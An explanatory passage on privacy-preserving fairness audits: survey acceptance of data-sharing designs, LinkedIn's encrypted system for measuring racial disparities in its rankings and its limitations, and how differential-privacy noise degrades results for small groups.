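| Feature | Average acceptance |
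|---|---|
| Anonymisation and encryption | 76 |
| The same, with data split between organisations | 86 |
| A research centre stores the data | 77 |
| A specialised commercial company stores the data | 57 |
| Auditors or regulators collect the data | 74 |
| Companies that develop hiring systems collect the data | 64 |
| No payment | 40 |
| A $5 gift card | 80 |

Splitting the data made people more comfortable, and they trusted research centres and regulators more than companies. But when they had to choose between complete designs, payment influenced them most, although they had ranked it last when asked directly what mattered. Auditors may therefore need to pay people, but if the payment is too generous, consent may no longer be freely given.

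Participants were also more willing to share data for developing and evaluating a hiring system (79) than for evaluation alone (72). He and colleagues suggest that people felt their data would contribute more to fairness if it was also used in development.

Non-white participants were more accepting of basic anonymisation and encryption than white participants (80 versus 74), which is encouraging because an audit needs enough people from minorities.

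These scores don't predict how many people would take part. A score of 86 is an average rating, not the share of people who would agree, and the participants had already signed up to answer paid surveys. In practice, participation can be low. LinkedIn invites its American members to state their race or ethnicity, and only about 6% have done so.

### A working system at LinkedIn

LinkedIn therefore estimates its members' race, using a system that keeps the estimates from the teams whose products it tests. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, in which a testing team handles the race data and a product team holds the AI system's results.

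1. The testing team calculates the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic groups, mostly from surnames and locations. It also uses the answers of members who stated their race, after randomly changing about 5% of them.
2. Each team encrypts its list of member IDs, and the other team encrypts the list again. The order of encryption makes no difference, so the same member gets the same code on both lists. The testing team can then match the records without knowing whose they are, and deletes the codes.
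3. The product team encrypts each member's result in a way that allows the testing team to add results together, or multiply them by a known number, without decrypting them.
4. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's race probabilities and adds up the products for each group.
5. The product team decrypts only the final figures.

Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 of belonging to a group, and the system made a mistake about the first and third. The group's weighted total of mistakes is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and its weighted total of people is 1.6, so its error rate is 81%. Before sending the two totals for decryption, the testing team multiplies them by the same random number, say 7. The product team sees 9.1 and 11.2, which give the same rate but don't reveal the original totals.

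LinkedIn has used the system on two of its rankings. For a ranking of members, it compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six positions. For a ranking of items recommended to members, it found no significant difference in quality between the six groups.

The second test did not cover a representative set of members. Every group's quality score was below 80% of the score for the full test data, probably because the researchers had to exclude members outside the United States and in states with stricter privacy laws. The comparison between groups may still be valid for the members it covered, but it provides little evidence about the others.

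LinkedIn's test for bias could also miss a moderate disparity, because LinkedIn reports one only if the groups' margins of error don't overlap. With two separate samples and a margin of 3 points on each, a gap of about 4.2 points would be statistically significant, but the margins would overlap until the gap reached 6 points. This caution makes some sense when comparing six groups, because a false alarm is more likely across 15 pairs than in a single comparison.

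Encryption doesn't make the race estimates more accurate, either. The system uses the same kind of weighting that understated racial gaps in the American mortgage data, so the true differences could be larger than those it measures. It also depends on census tables of surnames by race, which many European countries don't have.

Both teams work for LinkedIn, and LinkedIn chooses which systems to test and what to publish. The system is good evidence that a large company can routinely run this kind of measurement without building a permanent database of members' race. It does much less to address Andrus and Villeneuve's concern about private control. Airbnb and Meta have built related systems that involve outside organisations, which could make them easier to trust.

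### Why privacy noise is hardest on small groups

Secure computation hides the inputs but not the result, which can still reveal sensitive data about a person. If an audit counts 12 disabled employees on Monday and 11 on Tuesday, and only one employee left in between, anyone who sees both counts and knows who left can infer that she was disabled.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that the published result would be almost as likely without any particular person's data. More exactly, for any two datasets that differ in one person and any set of possible results S,

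P(result in S with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without the person).

The reverse must also hold. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. One person can change a count by at most 1, and a standard method hides that change by adding noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 when ε is 0.1.

The noise doesn't depend on the size of the group, because it only has to hide one person. Changing the number of people a model misses by 14 changes the miss rate by 35 percentage points in a group of 40, but by only 0.35 points in a group of 4,000. The table compares this with the ordinary effect of chance on a miss rate of 30%.

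| People in the group | Chance alone | Noise at ε = 0.1 | Noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2 points | 35 points | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 3.5 points | 0.35 points |
| 4,000 | 0.7 points | 0.35 points | 0.04 points |

Even a strong privacy setting adds less uncertainty than chance does to the result for the largest group, but it makes the result for the smallest group useless. A weaker setting would distort that result much less. An auditor who publishes more results must also add more noise to each. With the simplest method, releasing ten counts about the same people under the same overall privacy limit requires ten times as much noise per count as releasing one.

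He et al. cite a finding that fairness measurements are reliable at an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 people, or about 0.05 with more than 5,000. Those figures may be too optimistic for a rare group. If only 40 of the 1,000 people belong to it, noise at an ε of 0.5 would typically shift its rate by about 7 percentage points.

LinkedIn adds its noise earlier, to the answers of members who stated their race. It keeps each answer with 94.7% probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five groups at random. If 100 of 10,000 respondents belong to a small group, about 95 of them keep their correct label, while about 104 of the other 9,900 are wrongly given the small group's label. More than half of the people recorded in the group would then not belong to it. An analyst who knows the replacement rate can correct the totals on average, but the corrected figures are less precise.

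An auditor can reduce these errors by merging small groups, as LinkedIn did in its first test to get enough data, but this can hide a failure that affects only one of those groups. Recruiting more people from a small group works better, though it means asking more people for sensitive information. The auditor could also leave out the noise and show the exact results only to a regulator, but then people in the group would have to trust the regulator's account of how the system treats them.
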